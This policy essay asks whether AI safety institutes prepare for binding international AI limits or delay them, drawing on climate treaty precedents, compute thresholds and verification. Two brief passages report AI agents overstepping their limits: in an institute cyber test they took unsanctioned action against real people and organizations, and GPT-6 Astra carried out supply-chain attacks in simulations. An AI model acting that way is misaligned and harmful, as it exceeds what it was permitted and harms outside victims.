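A framework convention would also make the international question easier to test. *Beyond a piecemeal approach* examines this kind of treaty, in which governments first accept general obligations and later specify them in protocols. The UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol followed that pattern. If an AI convention set a deadline for its first protocol, observers could see whether governments missed the deadline and what reasons they gave.

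### Whether the sponsors opposed limits

Unlike the Partnership's main sponsors, the governments behind AI safety cooperation have not all opposed binding limits. The European Union has its own AI law, Canada endorsed the Call for Control, and Britain's current government has promised to legislate.

Since 2025, the American centre has been the closest parallel to the Partnership, because its instructions include protecting American companies from binding foreign rules. However, it began under President Biden, who had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the centre changed its name. His government's opposition to limits therefore came before the renamed centre, just as American opposition to Kyoto came before the Partnership.

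*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) offers another explanation for that opposition. It describes a widespread claim that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and argues that doing so would make them less secure. An official who believes the claim would reject limits with or without an institute to point to. The US Senate's insistence on commitments from China and India had much the same effect on climate policy.

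### What a limit on AI would need

A limit has to specify which systems it covers. Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of one) in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

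But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a smaller model may be capable of the same harm. Institutes test for harmful abilities directly, so their work could eventually support a better threshold, such as the share of simulated cyberattacks a model completes. The network's members are already trying to make such tests consistent, and the UK AI Security Institute lists a February 2026 post on where they agree about testing and which questions remain open.

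An agreement between rivals also needs a way to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, explains that governments may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. Researchers have proposed many verification methods but done less to explain how to combine them or put them into practice.

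Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. Governments willing to admit inspectors would therefore not have to wait for all the research to finish.

The institutes mostly test models to discover something new about them, while verification checks a claim someone has already made. For example, a tester might try to find out what data a company used to train a model. A verifier would receive the model and a set of data, and check whether the company used that data to train it.

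The distinction affects which work rivals can share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas. The table gives examples of the benefits and risks the paper identifies.

| Area | Possible benefit | Possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Both sides trust the method | Inspectors learn about sensitive hardware, or a partner inserts a hidden way to cheat |
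| Protocols and good practice | Common definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident | Governments push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or computing power | The same resources help someone build more capable systems |
| Evaluations | Countries can use one another's test results | Testers reveal security secrets or ways to improve a model's performance |

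Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols easier for rivals to share than infrastructure and evaluations. They assessed only the risks, so their ranking does not show which work would contribute most to a treaty. Still, the network of AI safety institutes has concentrated on evaluations and does not include China, so its work is better suited to national laws than to a treaty between the United States and China.

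Bucknall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent that favours the preparation view. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it remained unratified for years, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The two governments then agreed new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

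The experiment helped because it answered a specific objection to a limit both governments had already signed. No such limit exists for AI, so solving the verification problem would not oblige anyone to take the next step.

The climate record may nevertheless understate how much research could help AI safety cooperation. Officials can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from its fuel use, so measuring them was never the main obstacle to a cap. Governments have not yet agreed on what to measure for AI.

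### Safety research that speeds capability or deployment

Some safety techniques also make AI more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Testers can also make AI more capable by accident. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps them find the limits of its abilities, but it also significantly improves its performance on many tasks. Most evaluations measure a system without improving it, though, so Bucknall and colleagues thought evaluations were unlikely to advance the most capable models directly.

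Testing may do more to speed deployment. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model. The testing made GPT-5 safer. It also brought the release forward if the weaknesses would otherwise have delayed it, but the available evidence does not show whether they would have.

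Climate policy offers a partial parallel. More efficient equipment can keep a coal plant profitable for longer, and critics say Japan's ammonia projects do the same. Technical improvements still reduce risk in both fields, but they are a poor substitute for a limit if the main danger comes from building more plants or more capable models.

A much larger research programme could bring greater benefits and greater risks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. This body might only supply computing power to large AI projects. A "CERN for AI Safety" would study how to understand and control AI systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a similar safety project, with its own engineers and computing power and access to companies' models.

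*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says that even a project limited to safety could spread techniques with dangerous uses and give leading companies less reason to do their own safety research. It recommends involving those companies' researchers and restricting membership. Restricting membership would make a project with China harder to arrange.

Testing can also do harm directly. The UK AI Security Institute has disclosed that, during one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" directed at real people and organizations.

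### What a delay costs

If a partnership delayed an emissions cap by five years, the direct result would be about five years of extra emissions. The effects of delaying AI rules could be much harder to predict. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubled every six months, a five-year delay would allow ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase. Mercury talks started five years after the European Union first requested them. Cihon and colleagues warned in 2020 that moving between forums could delay or weaken rules on urgent AI issues.

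Delay would matter most if an early failure were irreversible. *Signals in the Noise* points out that some regulation improves with experience, but that losing control of an AI system might not leave time to learn.

The speed of AI progress also makes a conventional treaty less attractive. Almost ten years passed between the Berlin meeting and Kyoto's entry into force. If an AI treaty took as long and relied on a fixed technical threshold, the threshold would probably be out of date by the time it took effect. A rule based on tests that institutes regularly update might last longer. Fast progress therefore makes the institutes' work more valuable, but it also makes it more harmful to use that work as an excuse for avoiding binding commitments.

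One set of proposals, published in Just Security, is meant to avoid the wait by letting governments start without creating a new treaty body. National institutes, including a Chinese one, would make binding commitments to exchange information within 24 to 48 hours when an AI system causes harm across borders. This would make part of the institutes' voluntary cooperation mandatory, but it would not restrict what companies build.

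### The four routes of displacement in AI

There is more evidence for political cover than for any other route. Rishi Sunak and Gavin Newsom both mentioned an institute's work when they declined to legislate. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, described the companies' support for such testing as part of wider attempts to hold off strict American and British rules.

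The evidence against the idea that the institutes provided political cover is that calls for binding limits grew while the institutes were working. But the calls might have grown faster without the institutes. British cabinet papers or a survey experiment could help settle this, but neither is available.

The evidence on rival templates is mixed. The White House accord borrows outside evaluation without making it enforceable, as critics would expect. But the leaders who signed the Call for Control asked for the institutes' main practice, testing before release, to be mandatory.

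China has also started a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says the organization is viewed as a rival to American-led efforts. It could make a single agreement harder to reach by dividing countries between forums, but rivalry with the United States is a different motive from avoiding limits. No treaty talks are under way, so there is no text to check for either forum's influence.

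There is least evidence on whether partnerships weaken countries' reasons to join an AI treaty, because no treaty with limits is open to them. Partnerships could have this effect if a "CERN for AI" offered computing power or advanced models without requiring countries to accept limits in return. Companies already receive expert testing without accepting a legal duty, which might weaken their interest in a law. But OpenAI works with the British institute and has still asked for mandatory national rules.

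Institutes could also divert people and money from regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that an established safety regulator typically costs more than £100 million a year, which is more than the British institute receives. Specialists may be harder to find than money, and Cihon and colleagues noted that separate organizations each have to hire scarce machine learning experts. An institute might take people a regulator needs, or train people who later work for one. Records of where institute staff came from and went next would help show which happens, but nobody seems to have assembled them. One body can also both test models and enforce a law, as the European Commission's AI Office shows.

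### Signs that would distinguish absorption from preparation

Institutes would hold meetings, add members and publish guidance whether they were reducing demand for limits or preparing for those limits. The table lists six more useful signs, which would differ between the two cases, and shows where each stood in November 2026.

| What to observe | Expected if cooperation prepares for limits | Expected if it absorbs demand for them | Position so far |
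|---|---|---|---|
| A model does badly in a test | The company has a legal duty to act | The company decides what to do | The EU can demand information and impose fines; Britain relies on cooperation |
| A company refuses access | The government makes access compulsory | The government accepts the refusal | Britain promised a law but has not introduced a bill |
| Officials draft a law or treaty | They use the institutes' tests or thresholds | They cite the institutes as a reason to wait | Some American senators want compulsory testing; treaty talks have not begun |
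| Institutes choose research topics | They work on thresholds and verification, including with rivals | They keep to general guidance | The network concentrates on evaluation methods, without China |
| Governments renew voluntary cooperation | They set a date to decide whether it is enough | They leave it open-ended | No common date is known |
| Results embarrass a company or government | The institute publishes them | The institute withholds them | Britain has published some; the American centre has stopped publishing its safety research |

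Researchers could track some of these signs systematically. Cihon and colleagues suggested surveying experts, mapping citations and comparing texts by computer to see whether AI institutions conflict, coordinate or fill gaps in the rules. Researchers could use the same methods to trace a threshold from an institute's report to a bill.

A recent test shows why the legal duty matters most. On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Such attacks reach victims through software they trust. A law could be based on a result this specific, but the institute had no power to make OpenAI respond.

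OpenAI might improve the model voluntarily, as it did with GPT-5. That would be good for safety, but it wouldn't show whether the institute was meant as preparation or political cover. If a government delayed a model from one of its own leading companies because of an institute's test, that would be much stronger evidence of preparation. A government that wanted the institute only for political cover would have little reason to hold back its own company.
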